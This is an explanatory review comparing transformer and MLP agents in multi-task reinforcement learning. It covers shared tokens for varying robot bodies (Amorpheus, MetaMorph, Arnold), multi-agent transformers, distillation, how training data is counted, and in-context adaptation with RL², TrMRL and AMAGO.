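# Transformer and MLP agents in multi-task reinforcement learning: transfer between tasks and the data each needs

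## What is compared: two network types, many tasks and several ways to count data

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. In most current work the agent is a neural network. Agents for a single task, such as making a simulated robot run, mostly use a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a stack of fully connected layers that turns one fixed-length list of numbers into another. Agents that handle many tasks often use a transformer, the network type behind large language models, which processes a set or sequence of vectors and mixes information between them through an operation called attention. Researchers disagree about what the transformer contributes. Skills might carry over between tasks because of attention, or because transformer agents usually train on far more data. Few experiments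 separate these explanations by changing only the network.

### Agents, tasks and benchmarks

At each time step t, the agent observes the state sₜ of its environment (joint angles, object positions, the pixels of a game screen), takes an action aₜ and receives a number, the reward rₜ, together with the next state. One such exchange is an environment step. The policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent aims for a high return, the sum Σ γᵗrₜ over an episode, where the discount factor γ gives later rewards less weight. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away has about 37% of the weight of an immediate one. A value function estimates the return the agent can expect from a given state, or from a given action in that state, if it keeps following its policy. Many algorithms train one network for the policy (the actor) and another for the value function (the critic).

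All this assumes that the state contains everything relevant to the decision. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2022) point out in *On Transforming Reinforcement Learning with Transformers* that when it does not, a policy that takes the last several observations as input is the better model. This applies to an agent that does not know which task it faces.

In multi-task reinforcement learning, one agent learns to earn reward in several distinct tasks. *Meta-World+* (McLean, Chatzaroulas et al., 2025) defines each task as its own environment. The tasks share the same sets of states and actions but may differ in dynamics, starting conditions and rewards. The agent learns a policy π(a|s, z), where z describes the task, to maximise the expected return averaged over tasks. How much two tasks must differ to count as separate is a matter of convention. *Benchmarking Massively Parallelized Multi-Task Reinforcement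 Learning for Robotics Tasks* (Joshi, Xu et al., 2025) counts a change in any part of the environment as a new task, so walking to fifty different places counts as fifty tasks, just as fifty manual skills do.

The simplest description z is a one-hot label, a list of zeros with a single one in the current task's position. A task embedding is a learned vector that also identifies the task. In *Scaling Tasks, Not Samples*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) attach one to the inputs of several parts of their agent. The two methods are similar because a one-hot label entering a fully connected layer selects one row of the weight matrix, and that row is itself a learned vector for the task. But an embedding can have fewer entries than there are tasks, and designers can feed it in anywhere. Conditioning on labels or embeddings is the dominant practice in online work, according to *Mixture-of-World Models*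 (2026), but neither contains useful information about a task absent from training. The alternative is to leave z out and let the agent infer the task from its recent history of states, actions and rewards.

Four benchmarks recur in this literature. Meta-World is a set of 50 simulated tasks for one robot arm, such as opening a drawer or pressing a button. It has sets of 10 and 50 tasks for multi-task training (MT10 and MT50) and others that test adaptation to five held-out tasks (ML10 and ML45). *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) is a collection of recorded datasets, typically of a million steps each, with simulators for testing the agents trained on them. MuJoCo is a physics engine, but papers often use its name for a handful of simulated walking and running tasks built on it. Atari refers to the video games of the Atari 2600 console. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012) introduced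 an interface through which researchers can run hundreds of these games.

Scores on benchmarks with the same name are not always comparable. Meta-World's reward functions changed at some point without documentation. When McLean and colleagues reran one multi-task method, PaCo, on MT10, it succeeded 26.2% of the time with the old rewards and 73.6% with the new ones. D4RL is still the default benchmark for learning from recorded data, but it depended on software that is no longer maintained, and Younis, Perez-Vicente and colleagues (2026) regenerated it in *Minari*. Their separate set of MuJoCo recordings uses stronger experts as the reference, so a score of 100 on the Walker2d task represents about 1.5 times the return it does in D4RL.

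### How each network treats its input

A two-layer MLP computes

f(x) = max(0, xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂

where x is the input list, W₁ and W₂ are matrices of learned weights, and b₁ and b₂ are learned offsets. The max sets negative numbers to zero; without it the two layers would collapse into a single linear map. Deeper MLPs repeat the pattern.

Each row of W₁ belongs to one position in the input. Meta-World's input has 39 numbers. Counting from zero, positions 0 to 2 hold the coordinates of the robot's hand, position 3 the opening of the gripper, positions 4 to 6 the coordinates of the first object, and positions 11 to 13 those of the second, or zeros if the task has only one object. The rest hold the objects' orientations, the same readings from the previous step and the goal coordinates. The weights for position 11 therefore learn only from tasks that have a second object. If the two objects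 swap places in the list, the MLP's output will generally change although the scene is the same, and nothing the weights learned about the first object applies to the second. Joshi and colleagues note that some positions also mean different things in different Meta-World tasks. When tasks differ in the number of sensors or joints, they cannot share a network, as *Policy Network Diffusion* (2026) observes, unless designers pad the shorter inputs with zeros.

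A transformer receives its input as tokens, vectors that may each stand for a sensor, a body part, an object or a time step. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the design for machine translation. Stack the n tokens as the rows of a matrix X. Three learned matrices turn X into queries Q = XW_Q, keys K = XW_K and values V = XW_V, and attention is

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

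The product QKᵀ compares each token's query with every token's key and gives an n-by-n table of scores. These scores are divided by √d, where d is the length of a query or key. If the entries of both are independent and have variance 1, their dot product has variance d, so without the division long vectors would give scores so large that learning nearly stalls. The softmax exponentiates each row of the table and rescales it to sum to one. Multiplying by V then gives each token a weighted average of the values. Suppose the token for a robot's knee has scaled scores of 2 with the hip, 1 with itself and 0 with the ankle. The weights are then 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the knee's new vector is mostly information about the hip. In another posture, the same learned matrices may produce quite different weights.

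Transformers run several such operations in parallel (eight in the original design), each with its own matrices, and join the results. Each token then passes through the same small MLP, which Vaswani and colleagues define with the two-layer formula above.

A transformer contains MLPs, so the usual contrast between the two is a little misleading. A transformer also divides the input into tokens, applies the same weights to all of them, and mixes them using weights that depend on the input. In an MLP, the weight between an input position and a unit in the next layer is the same for every input. A transformer's learned attention matrices are the same size for five tokens as for fifty, and reordering the tokens only reorders the outputs. Where order matters, designers add a positional encoding to each token, which restores some dependence on position. Transformer layers also include shortcut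 connections and normalisation, which a basic MLP lacks. An experiment that swaps one network for the other can therefore change five or six things at once.

This flexibility has drawbacks. The table of scores grows with the square of the number of tokens. *A Survey on Transformers in Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2023) also states that transformers often need significantly more training data than networks with strong built-in assumptions, such as convolutional and recurrent networks. An MLP has few built-in assumptions, so this statement does not establish whether transformers need more data than MLPs.

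### Four kinds of transfer

Researchers use "transfer" to mean gains from joint training, zero-shot transfer, faster fine-tuning or in-context adaptation. Evidence for one kind of transfer is weak evidence for the others.

Joint training brings a gain if an agent that learns many tasks together does better on them than agents trained on each task alone. Transfer is positive for a task that improves and negative for one that gets worse. Negative transfer can occur, for instance, when two tasks require opposite actions in similar states, so that training pushes the shared weights in opposite directions. An average across tasks can hide both kinds of transfer. In *Pix2Act* (2026), which describes a transformer-based policy for robot manipulation, joint training on six tasks gave an average score of 70.3, against 69.7 for separate training. The score rose from 81 to 88 on one clean-up task and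 fell from 79 to 72 on another, though some of that may be noise. The jointly trained policy converged in fewer epochs (passes through the training data), but a pass through six tasks' data presumably contains more training than a pass through one task's, so this advantage depends on counting training in epochs.

Zero-shot transfer means performing a new task with no training on it. An agent can score well on its training tasks and still fail at this. *Contextual Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Reef Monitoring* (2026) compared a single network that receives a description of the task with a separate network for each training task. In a simple grid world, both approaches reached similar final scores on the training tasks, and the separate networks learned slightly faster. On unseen tasks, the separate networks failed badly and ran into obstacles, while the single network's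 policies were more robust. In the more realistic underwater simulator, the difference disappeared.

Fine-tuning continues training an existing network on data from a new task. Transfer here means that the network needs less of that data than a network trained from scratch. The earlier training does not have to cover many tasks. For example, *Memory-Efficient Policy Libraries with Low-Rank Adaptation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) fully trains a policy on one Meta-World task and fine-tunes it for others.

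In in-context adaptation, the agent's weights stay fixed, and it adjusts its behavior because its input includes its recent actions and their results. RL², short for "fast reinforcement learning via slow reinforcement learning", works this way, with a policy conditioned on the whole history of interaction. Meta-World's adaptation tests require something similar by replacing the goal coordinates with zeros, so the agent has to find the goal by trial and error. The term "meta-reinforcement learning" covers both RL² and MAML, a method that prepares a network's initial weights for quick fine-tuning, so a result under that label can involve either in-context adaptation or fine-tuning.

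### Where the experience comes from

In online reinforcement learning the agent learns from its own ongoing interaction. On-policy methods use only experience from the current policy and then discard it. Off-policy methods keep old experience in a replay buffer and train on it repeatedly. Many methods of both sorts rely on temporal-difference learning, which moves a value estimate towards the reward received plus the estimated value of the next state:

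V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

with α a small step size. The target includes the agent's own estimate for s′, and an error there can spread. This is one reason why reinforcement learning is less stable than supervised training and more sensitive to the choice of network.

Offline reinforcement learning trains an agent on a fixed record of past interaction. The agent cannot try an action to check whether its value estimate is too high, so most methods keep the policy close to the recorded behaviour. Behaviour cloning is a simpler method that uses supervised learning to reproduce a demonstrator's actions. In its plain form it ignores rewards. The Decision Transformer, which Hu and colleagues class as conditional behaviour cloning, also takes a desired return as input.

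The choice between behaviour cloning and offline reinforcement learning matters more for some recordings than for others. If the recordings contain a route from A to B and another from B to C, a value-based method can in principle stitch them into a route from A to C that no demonstrator took. In the baselines of Younis and colleagues, on a maze dataset where stitching helps, behaviour cloning scored 20.0 and the offline method AWAC scored 86.7, but CQL, another offline method, scored only 20.7. On recordings of a simulated hopping robot, the averages of all six methods were within two points of each other.

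Distillation trains one network to imitate one or more trained networks. Robotics researchers have used it to merge specialist agents, each trained on one task, into a generalist that handles all the tasks. It can also turn a large, slow transformer into a small, fast network.

### Counting the data

Dorner (2021), in *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency*, defines sample efficiency as 1/S, where S is the number of samples an algorithm needs to reach a given score on a given task, so an algorithm that needs twice as many samples is half as efficient. Comparing scores after a fixed number of samples is harder to interpret, because an algorithm with twice the score may not be twice as good. With several tasks, there is more than one way to count the samples.

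Whether a generalist agent needs less data than specialists depends on how many of its skills are needed. Suppose a generalist trains on ten tasks for 1 million steps each and reaches 80% success on every one, while a specialist needs 2 million steps to reach 80% on any single task. The generalist trains for 10 million steps in total, half the 20 million that ten specialists would need. If only one skill is needed, however, the generalist uses five times as many steps as a specialist.

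Some published work fixes the number of steps per task, and some fixes the total. McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning Enables Parameter Scaling*, allow 2 million steps per task, which makes 20 million for MT10 and 100 million for MT50. On a plot against total steps, an agent on MT50 would look five times slower than one on MT10 even if both learned each task at the same rate. Liu and colleagues instead describe training on one, four and nine tasks with the same total number of steps, and report that average performance rose with the number of tasks. Units also vary: Atari papers tend to count frames, and agents usually hold each action for four frames, so 200 million frames usually correspond to 50 million decisions.

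For offline learning, the natural measure is the size of the dataset, or the share of it that the agent uses. The share can understate how much data was needed. For example, one common baseline clones only the best 10% of episodes by return, but someone had to record the other 90% to find them. Counts also usually leave out the data used to train the agent that generated the dataset. For D4RL's "medium" datasets, Fu and colleagues trained an agent online, stopped it early and then recorded a million steps of its behaviour, so an agent that learns from those steps also depends on the earlier training. Similarly, in distillation, the student may need little data because its teachers used a great deal.

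The number of gradient updates, or adjustments to the weights, per sample shows how much an algorithm trains on the data it collects. Joshi and colleagues compared two algorithms on MT10 in a simulator that runs thousands of copies of the environment at once. After 200 million frames, the on-policy method, PPO, had run for about 22 minutes and the off-policy method, SAC, for about 12 hours, largely because SAC makes many more updates per step. When SAC was limited to as many updates as PPO, the running times matched, but SAC's success rate fell to nearly zero. The algorithms also used different networks, each tuned for its best result, so the gap cannot be attributed to the algorithms alone.

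Training can take less time even when it uses more samples. In figures that Dorner collected, the Atari agent DQN took 9.5 days to train on 200 million frames in 2015, while MuZero in 2019 trained on 20 billion, a hundred times as many, in 12 hours on far more hardware. Joshi and colleagues conclude that training time matters more than sample efficiency when simulated samples are easy to generate. Sample efficiency matters more for a physical robot, because every step is slow and may break something. The choice of measure also affects the choice of network, since a transformer that learns as much as an MLP from the same number of steps may still take longer to train and to act.

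### Three positions

Researchers disagree about what makes multi-task agents work. Some credit attention, because a transformer applies the same weights to every token and computes the mixing from the input, which lets it reuse what it has learned across bodies, sensors and tasks, and work out a new task from recent experience. *One for All* (2026) takes this view and constructs attention weights so that passing data through the layers carries out temporal-difference learning. Others credit the data. They argue that transformer agents generalise because they imitate large recorded datasets covering many environments, and that attention is mainly a convenient way to learn from them. A third group argues that well-regularised MLPs perform as well as transformers. McLean and colleagues found that a plain feed-forward network, widened to the same number of parameters, matched or beat specialised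 multi-task architectures on Meta-World, though none of those architectures was a transformer. *Bigger, Regularized, Categorical* (2025) makes a similar case for large value networks shared between tasks.

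## The case for attention: one network for different bodies and sensors

A simulated elbow with six muscles and a pair of simulated legs with eighty produce different observations and need different commands, so one agent can control both only if its network handles inputs and outputs of different lengths. A transformer takes one token per sensor or muscle, however many there are, whereas an MLP needs shorter inputs padded with zeros. If a muscle has the same token in every task, the transformer may also reuse what it learned about that muscle in one task when it performs another. This reuse would matter more than accepting inputs of any length, which is mostly a convenience, and it should lead to higher scores or less training.

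### What padding costs

In *My Body is a Cage*, Kurin, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2020) call two tasks incompatible when their states or actions have different numbers of dimensions, and state that an MLP cannot represent a policy for both. Padding the states and actions to a common size avoids this problem but has drawbacks.

Suppose three tasks have 20, 60 and 120 sensor values, with no sensor in common. One way to train a single MLP on all three is to give every sensor its own input position, which makes the input 200 numbers wide. On the first task, 180 of those numbers are zero. If the first hidden layer has 512 units, the first task uses 10,240 of that layer's 102,400 weights. The gradient of a weight is proportional to the input it multiplies, so a zero input doesn't train the weights attached to it. Each task therefore trains only its own block of first-layer weights, and the tasks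 can share only the later layers. A fourth task with new sensors would need a wider input and a new block of untrained weights.

Designers can instead make the input as wide as the largest task needs, here 120 positions, and have each task fill it from the first position. All three tasks then train the weights of the first 20 positions, but a position may hold a knee angle in one task and a fingertip coordinate in another. *Distilling Morphology-Conditioned Hypernetworks for Efficient Universal Morphology Control* (Xiong, Vuorio and colleagues, 2024) describes this problem for robots with different limbs. Researchers usually number the limbs by following each branch of the body to its end before starting the next, but no such rule gives matching limbs the same number on every robot. A padded MLP can therefore fit accidental patterns in the numbering and then do badly on a new robot.

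A transformer would receive 20, 60 or 120 tokens in the three tasks. A common way to make a token is to multiply the sensor's reading by a learned vector and add a second learned vector that identifies the sensor. The attention matrices and the small MLPs are the same for every token, so all three tasks train them. But if each sensor has its own identity vector and no two tasks share a sensor, only one task trains each identity vector, as with each block of the padded MLP's first layer. To transfer knowledge about sensors between tasks, designers have to build the identity vectors from parts that recur across tasks, such as "left", "knee" and "angle".

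Using one token per reading also takes more computation, since 120 tokens need 14,400 attention scores and 20 tokens need 400. Boige, Flet-Berliac and colleagues (2024), in *PASTA*, measured how much the finer division helps. They pretrained transformers of about 7 million parameters on recordings of four simulated bodies, with either one token for the whole state or one for each of its components, and then trained policies on the resulting representations. Component tokens did at least as well in all 16 combinations of body and test. When imitating an expert on the Hopper, a one-legged robot, policies reached 1.08 times the expert's return with component tokens and 0.85 with whole-state tokens, while an MLP that took the raw readings reached 0.90. With faulty sensors on the four-legged Ant, the scores were 0.72 for component tokens, 0.62 for whole-state tokens and 0.08 for the MLP. The MLP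 had no pretraining, however, so its poor score on the Ant may have little to do with the lack of attention. The comparison between the two kinds of token is more reliable, because the transformers had the same architecture.

### Bodies as sets of limbs

Researchers first handled varying bodies with graph neural networks, in which each limb is a node that passes messages to the limbs attached to it. Kurin and colleagues rewired two of these networks to test the common assumption that they worked because their connections matched the body. In Shared Modular Policies, connecting every limb directly to one central node worked as well as the true layout, but connecting the limbs in a line worked worse. In NerveNet, all the layouts scored about the same. Kurin and colleagues suspected that the real difficulty was distance, because information from one foot takes several hops to reach the other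 and some of it can be lost at each hop.

Amorpheus replaces the fixed connections between limbs with attention, so that every limb can draw on information from every other in a single step. Each token holds one limb's type, position relative to the torso, velocities and joint angle. After three attention layers, a small network turns each limb's vector into that limb's action. Amorpheus used the same training algorithm and limb readings as Shared Modular Policies, but learned faster and reached higher returns on nearly every set of bodies. It also handled sets that mixed cheetah-like bodies with others, on which the older method had been unstable. The attention weights changed in time with the gait. In the first layer, for instance, the weight on an upper leg was highest as it neared the ground.

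This comparison favours attention over fixed wiring, and it is one of the few in which little besides the network changed. It does not show how attention compares with an MLP, because Kurin and colleagues did not test a padded MLP.

*MetaMorph* (Gupta, Fan and colleagues, 2022) applied the idea to 100 robots at once. The robots came from UNIMAL, a family of simulated bodies, each built from a sphere and a varying number of cylindrical limbs. Each token combines a module's current readings with its length, radius, density, joint range and motor gearing. Without these physical details, the network failed to learn to control such varied robots. On flat ground and among obstacles, the single transformer matched the average reward of 100 two-layer MLPs, one trained for each robot. On rough terrain it finished slightly below them. The transformer needed 100 million training iterations for all the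 robots together, a fifth of the 500 million needed by the MLPs at 5 million each.

That fivefold saving has at least two possible sources, the network and joint training, because the transformer trained on all the robots together and each MLP trained on only one. The baselines did not include a padded MLP trained on all 100 robots, which would have separated the two effects. The only other jointly trained design, a graph network, levelled off at between a third and a half of the transformer's reward. Gupta and colleagues also directed more of the experience to robots that kept falling over early. Without this adjustment, 10 to 15% of the robots never learned to move well.

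MetaMorph offers evidence of transfer. On 100 new robots, the pretrained network performed well before any further training, and fine-tuning reached a given reward with two to three times less training than starting from scratch. The saving was about the same when the new robots also faced a new task, such as climbing out of a bowl. This saving excludes the 100 million iterations of pretraining, and because the study did not test a pretrained MLP, the result is clearer evidence for training on many bodies than for attention. Gupta and colleagues also numbered the modules branch by branch and added a learned vector for each number, which improved the results considerably. Although their best network treated each module as a token, it therefore still relied to some extent on the same arbitrary numbering that causes problems for a padded MLP.

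### Teams of agents

In games with several cooperating agents, the length of the input depends on how many allies and enemies are present. UPDeT (2021), an early transformer for this setting, splits an agent's observation into one token per visible unit and matches those units with groups of actions, as Wen, Kuba and colleagues (2022) explain in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning is A Sequence Modeling Problem*. Their Multi-Agent Transformer (MAT) makes each agent a token. An encoder mixes the agents' observations, and a decoder then chooses each agent's action in turn, taking the earlier choices into account.

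Agents can share weights without attention. In a StarCraft battle with a team of 25 identical marines, HAPPO, which trains a separate network for each marine, won 0.6% of the time. MAPPO, which uses one network for all the marines but is not a transformer, won every battle, as did MAT. UPDeT won 2.8%. Wen and colleagues attribute MAPPO's advantage over HAPPO to sharing, which lets each marine learn from the experience of all 25.

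Their transfer test is stronger evidence for attention. They pretrained MAT and MAPPO on eight kinds of battle, with 10 million examples in total, then trained them further on six others. With a tenth of the usual new data, MAT won 71% of battles between 27 marines and 30, against 27% for MAPPO and almost none for a MAT trained from scratch on the same data. With less new data or none, the ranking was less clear. In the 27-against-30 battle, MAPPO won 9% with no new training and MAT won none. In a small battle with 1% of the usual new data, MAPPO won 43% and MAT 16%. On a running robot with one joint disabled, however, MAT was ahead in five of six cases before any retraining. Some of MAT's advantage may come from extra information rather than the network, because its agents act on one another's observations and choices, while each MAPPO agent acts only on its own.

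*MARL-GPT* (Nesterova, Kolosov and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to giving tokens a common meaning. It turns every number in an observation into a token and adds four learned vectors, which represent the property being measured, the team, the agent's index within the team and the time step. An ally's health and an enemy's health therefore share a property vector but have different team vectors. A single network of this kind was competitive with specialised methods in StarCraft battles, simulated football and steering many robots through mazes. It learned offline from recordings of expert agents, with 400 million for StarCraft, 100 million for football and a billion for the mazes. The shared tokens made it possible to pool these recordings, but the result doesn't show how much the tokens or the pooled recordings each contributed.

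### Arnold: 14 tasks for simulated muscles

*Arnold* (An, Chiappa and colleagues, 2025) tested shared tokens more directly. It used a transformer with 4.5 million parameters to control four models of the human body: an elbow with 6 muscles, a hand with 39, an arm and hand with 63, and a pair of legs with 80. Eleven of the 14 tasks use only the hand. In five of these, a fingertip must reach a point, and in the other six, the hand turns a pen, a die or a pair of balls. The remaining three tasks are bending the elbow to a given angle, moving an object into a box and walking to a target.

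The network identifies each token by adding vectors from a vocabulary of 214 elements. For the length of the right soleus, a calf muscle, it adds the vectors for "right", "soleus", "muscle" and "length". For the left soleus, "left" replaces "right". Outputs use the same scheme. Each muscle has a token that describes it, gathers information from the sensor tokens through attention and produces that muscle's activation.

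An and colleagues measured the share of time steps in which an agent meets its target, and divided it by the share for a specialist trained on that task. A score of 100% means the agent does as well as the specialist, which can still miss its target often. For example, the specialist for moving objects meets its target in only 34% of steps. The main training runs lasted 50 million steps across all tasks combined, with more steps for the harder tasks.

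| Network | Training | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Padded MLP with a task label | Reinforcement learning (PPO) | 30.9% |
| Padded MLP with a task label | Reinforcement learning (SAC), stopped at 20 million steps | 2.8% |
| Transformer, a separate vector for every input and output | PPO | 3.8% |
| Transformer, shared vocabulary | PPO | 47.2% |
| Transformer, a separate vocabulary for each task | Cloning specialists on the agent's own states | 68.3% |
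| Transformer, shared vocabulary | Cloning specialists on the specialists' states | 81.1% |
| Transformer, shared vocabulary | Cloning specialists on the agent's own states | 98.2% |
| Final Arnold agent | As above, then cloning improved specialists | 104.7% |

The transformers that scored 3.8% and 47.2% had the same attention layers, and both accepted inputs of any length. The lower-scoring one lacked only the common vocabulary, and it scored about an eighth as high as the padded MLP. Attention therefore helped here only when the tokens had meanings that carried over from one sensor, muscle or task to another.

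Even then, the transformer's entire 16-point lead over the MLP came from the five fingertip tasks, where the transformer averaged 83% and the MLP 35%. Over the other nine tasks, the MLP was slightly ahead, at 29% against 27%. The MLP did much better at turning the two balls clockwise (61% against 20%), and neither network learned to walk or to move the object. The fingertip tasks use the same hand with much the same muscles and differ mainly in which finger must reach its target, so a shared vocabulary should help most there. The networks also differed in depth. The MLP had two hidden layers of 512 units, while the transformer had six encoder layers and six more in the decoder that chose the actions.

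Imitation raised the score more than the network did. In ordinary behaviour cloning, the student learns from states that the specialist visits. Once it acts on its own, small errors take it into states it has never trained on, where it makes larger errors. An and colleagues therefore let the student act and had the specialist supply the right action for each state the student reached. On the walking task, this raised the score from 7% to 91%. For the last stage, they copied the student, improved the copies on single tasks with PPO and used the better ones as new teachers. The final agent scored 74 points higher than the padded MLP. The transformer with its vocabulary accounts for 16 of those points, cloning for 51 and the last stage for 7.

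Cloning also made the vocabulary matter less. The cloned transformer still reached 68.3% with a separate vocabulary for each task. Separate vocabularies are a milder handicap than the one that produced the 3.8% score, because "muscle" and "length" keep their meaning within a task, so the two scores are not quite comparable.

The 50 million steps do not include the training of the teachers. The specialists for the ball-turning and object tasks were winning entries in research competitions, and the ball-turning specialists had learned through a purpose-built sequence of easier exercises. The walking specialist had learned by imitating recorded human motion. Arnold's score measures how well one network can learn skills that other agents had already acquired through considerable training.

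### What carried over in Arnold

To test transfer, An and colleagues pretrained the network on ten tasks for 50 million steps, then trained it further on each of the other four: reaching with the little finger, reaching with the middle finger, turning a pen and turning a die. The pretrained network reached the specialist's level well before a randomly initialised one did, and the difference was largest for the pen and the die. Both networks learned from rewards and by imitating a specialist. All four new tasks use the hand, as did seven of the pretraining tasks, so the experiment shows that the network can transfer to new goals and objects with a body it had already trained on. It does not test transfer to a new body or compare the transformer with a pretrained MLP.

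The network could not perform the new tasks without training on them. An and colleagues explain that these tasks contain objects or combinations of vocabulary entries that were not in its earlier training. A vocabulary lets designers describe a new sensor using existing entries, but the network must still learn how the new combination affects control.

They also looked for patterns of muscle commands shared across tasks. Neuroscientists call a group of muscles that act together a "muscle synergy", and a small set of synergies might serve many tasks. The researchers restricted the hand's 39 muscle commands to a few combined patterns and checked whether the agent could still do its tasks. Relatively few patterns were enough for one task, but a set common to all 11 hand tasks had to be considerably larger. The patterns differed far more between tasks than between Arnold and the specialists on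 the same task. Smaller networks gave the same result, so spare capacity does not explain why the patterns differ between tasks.

Gupta and colleagues had drawn a more hopeful conclusion from MetaMorph. They estimated that its attention weights contained few independent patterns, with groups of limbs active together, and took this as a sign of synergies. But all the robots they examined were trying to move forward, and they did not test whether the robots depended on those patterns. The Arnold experiment altered the commands themselves and covered different skills, so it is stronger evidence about transfer between tasks.

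The jointly trained transformer moved more smoothly, by three of four measures, than the same transformer trained on one task at a time. Together with the faster learning on new tasks, this suggests that the tasks share something more general than muscle patterns.

### The same teachers for other networks

An and colleagues cloned specialists into MLPs only one task at a time, as part of the synergy analysis. They did not test a padded MLP with the multi-task cloning that raised the transformer's score from 47.2% to 98.2%, so it is unclear how much of the final score depends on the transformer.

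In *A System for Morphology-Task Generalization via Unified Representation and Behavior Distillation*, Furuta, Iwasawa and colleagues (2022) trained a separate policy for each of many combinations of body and goal, recorded the successful behaviour, and cloned it into MLPs, graph networks and transformers. The bodies included ants, worms, centipedes and UNIMAL robots, and the goals ranged from placing a foot on a target to touching a moving ball. A transformer with one token per limb and extra tokens for the goals did best, improving on the alternatives by 23% on the training tasks and by 14 to 18% on unseen ones. Splitting the same information into a long string of discrete tokens gave worse results than keeping each limb's readings together.

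Xiong and colleagues trained a padded MLP to imitate a single transformer teacher that controlled many UNIMAL robots. The MLP performed worse than its teacher, especially on robots absent from training. They suggest this happened because limbs are numbered arbitrarily and because a compact MLP may have enough capacity for one robot but not for hundreds. A larger MLP might solve the capacity problem but not the numbering problem.

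They then removed the numbering problem without using a transformer as the controller. A hypernetwork, which is a network that outputs the weights of another network, reads a description cᵢ of each limb and produces that limb's share of an MLP's first layer:

h = σ(Σᵢ [W(cᵢ)sᵢ + b(cᵢ)])

Here sᵢ holds the limb's current readings, W(cᵢ) and b(cᵢ) are the generated weights and offsets, and σ is the activation function. The output layer works similarly. A limb's weights depend on what the limb is and how it fits into the body, rather than on its place in a list. The resulting MLPs matched the transformer teacher on familiar and unseen robots, with 67 to 160 times less computation per step.

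These MLPs control a robot without using attention, so skills can carry over to a new body without attention at every step. Attention still helped produce the MLPs, since both the teacher and the part of the hypernetwork that processes the limb descriptions were transformers. That part of the hypernetwork has to run only once per robot. When Xiong and colleagues trained the hypernetwork directly by reinforcement learning, it was unstable and did much worse than the transformer.

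On this evidence, a padded MLP might gain a great deal from Arnold's teachers and still perform worse than the transformer, as the padded MLP did on the UNIMAL robots. The size of the gap is hard to predict because Arnold's bodies overlap. The arm model extends the hand model, so the two share many muscles. The padding argument for attention is even weaker when all the tasks use one robot with one set of sensors, as in Meta-World.

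## The case for attention: working out the task from recent experience

A transformer may still help when all the tasks share one robot, because it can also take a history of earlier time steps as input. Each token combines the observation, action and reward from one time step, and attention lets the current step use information from earlier ones. The agent could then adapt to a task from this history, without a task label or further training.

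### A maze with two possible goals

For example, an agent might start in the middle of a straight corridor, three steps from each end. One end holds the goal, which gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and the other is empty. The goal stays in place for two episodes, then a coin toss decides where it goes next. The agent sees its own position but isn't told where the goal is.

Suppose the goal is on the right and the agent first walks left. After three steps it finds an empty end and turns back. One step later it is back in a position where it previously walked left, and if its policy depends only on position and always walks left from there, it will keep returning to the empty end. An agent that remembers the empty end can keep going right and reach the goal after nine steps in total. In the second episode it can walk straight to the goal in three. Over both episodes it needs 6 steps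 if its first guess is correct and 12 if not, an average of 9. An agent that forgets everything between episodes needs 6 or 18, an average of 12.

Nobody has to program the switch from one end to the other. The policy becomes π(a|hₜ), where hₜ is the history of states, actions and rewards up to step t, and training maximises

E[ Σ γᵗrₜ ]

with the sum running over both episodes and the average over randomly drawn mazes. Early in training the agent wanders. When it happens to go right after finding the left end empty, a reward follows, so the updates make that choice more likely after that history. Eventually the weights contain a general rule for searching, and the history contains the goal's location in the current maze.

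Attention can look that location up directly. If the first episode took nine steps, the second begins with ten tokens, counting the current one. Suppose the learned matrices give the rewarded step a score of 4 and the others 0. The softmax then gives the rewarded step 86% of the weight, and its value vector can carry the position where the reward occurred. A recurrent network instead processes one step at a time and keeps a summary of fixed size, called the hidden state. It has to store the goal's location in this summary and preserve it through every later step.

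### From recurrent networks to transformers

Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) trained recurrent networks this way in *RL²*. At each step, the network receives the new state, the last action, its reward and a flag that marks the end of an episode. Its hidden state carries over between episodes in the same environment and is reset in a new one. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm slowly adjusts the weights across many environments, and the network adapts quickly within each one by updating its hidden state. In one test, the agent had two episodes to find the same target in a small maze, using images from inside the maze. Across 1,000 new mazes, its successful routes averaged 52.4 steps in the first episode and 39.1 in the second. Sometimes it forgot where the target was and searched again. These figures come from the best run, and performance varied greatly with the initial weights.

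Duan and colleagues also tested the recurrent network on bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown chances of reward. With 50 options and 500 choices, the network averaged a total reward of 438.9, against 463.7 for the Gittins index, a classical method. When they trained the same kind of network to imitate the Gittins choices, it performed as well as the index. The network could therefore represent a better strategy than reinforcement learning had found, so a weak result from a recurrent agent may reflect its training more than its architecture.

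Melo (2022), in *Transformers are Meta-Reinforcement Learners*, replaced the recurrent network with a transformer and named the agent TrMRL. It turns each step's state, action, reward and end flag into a vector φₙ. At step t, attention then computes

μₜ = Σₙ wₜₙ W_V φₙ

up to a constant factor, with weights wₜₙ that sum to one. Melo interprets μₜ as a description of the task, built mostly from the remembered steps that are most relevant to the current one. Later layers refine the description, and the policy uses the result to choose an action.

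In one test, a simulated runner called HalfCheetah had to match a target speed that the agent could not see. TrMRL reached its best performance after about 20 steps. After training only on target speeds from 0 to 3, it also beat all four alternatives, including RL², on speeds between 3 and 4. But the recurrent method VariBAD did better on a Meta-World pushing task. Melo attributes this to VariBAD's explicit representation of uncertainty, which helps when the same few steps could belong to several tasks.

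The target speed is easy to identify because rewards arrive at every step. *Efficient Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (Shala, Biedenkapp and colleagues, 2025) reports that TrMRL reads only the five most recent transitions. That is enough when rewards are frequent, but an agent that must remember a discovery from several episodes ago needs a longer history.

Grigsby, Fan and Zhu (2023) built AMAGO, an agent for this purpose. It trains off-policy and passes each long sequence of past steps through one transformer. At every step, the transformer's output goes to a small actor and a small critic, both feed-forward networks. Training was difficult to stabilise because, when a task depends on recalling a particular step, attention concentrates on that step, and the attention scores can grow until learning collapses. Grigsby and colleagues limited the size of queries, keys and values, added normalisation,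 and trained value estimates for many discount factors at once. A simpler version without these changes collapsed in 9 of 39 memory tasks, while AMAGO remained stable in all 39.

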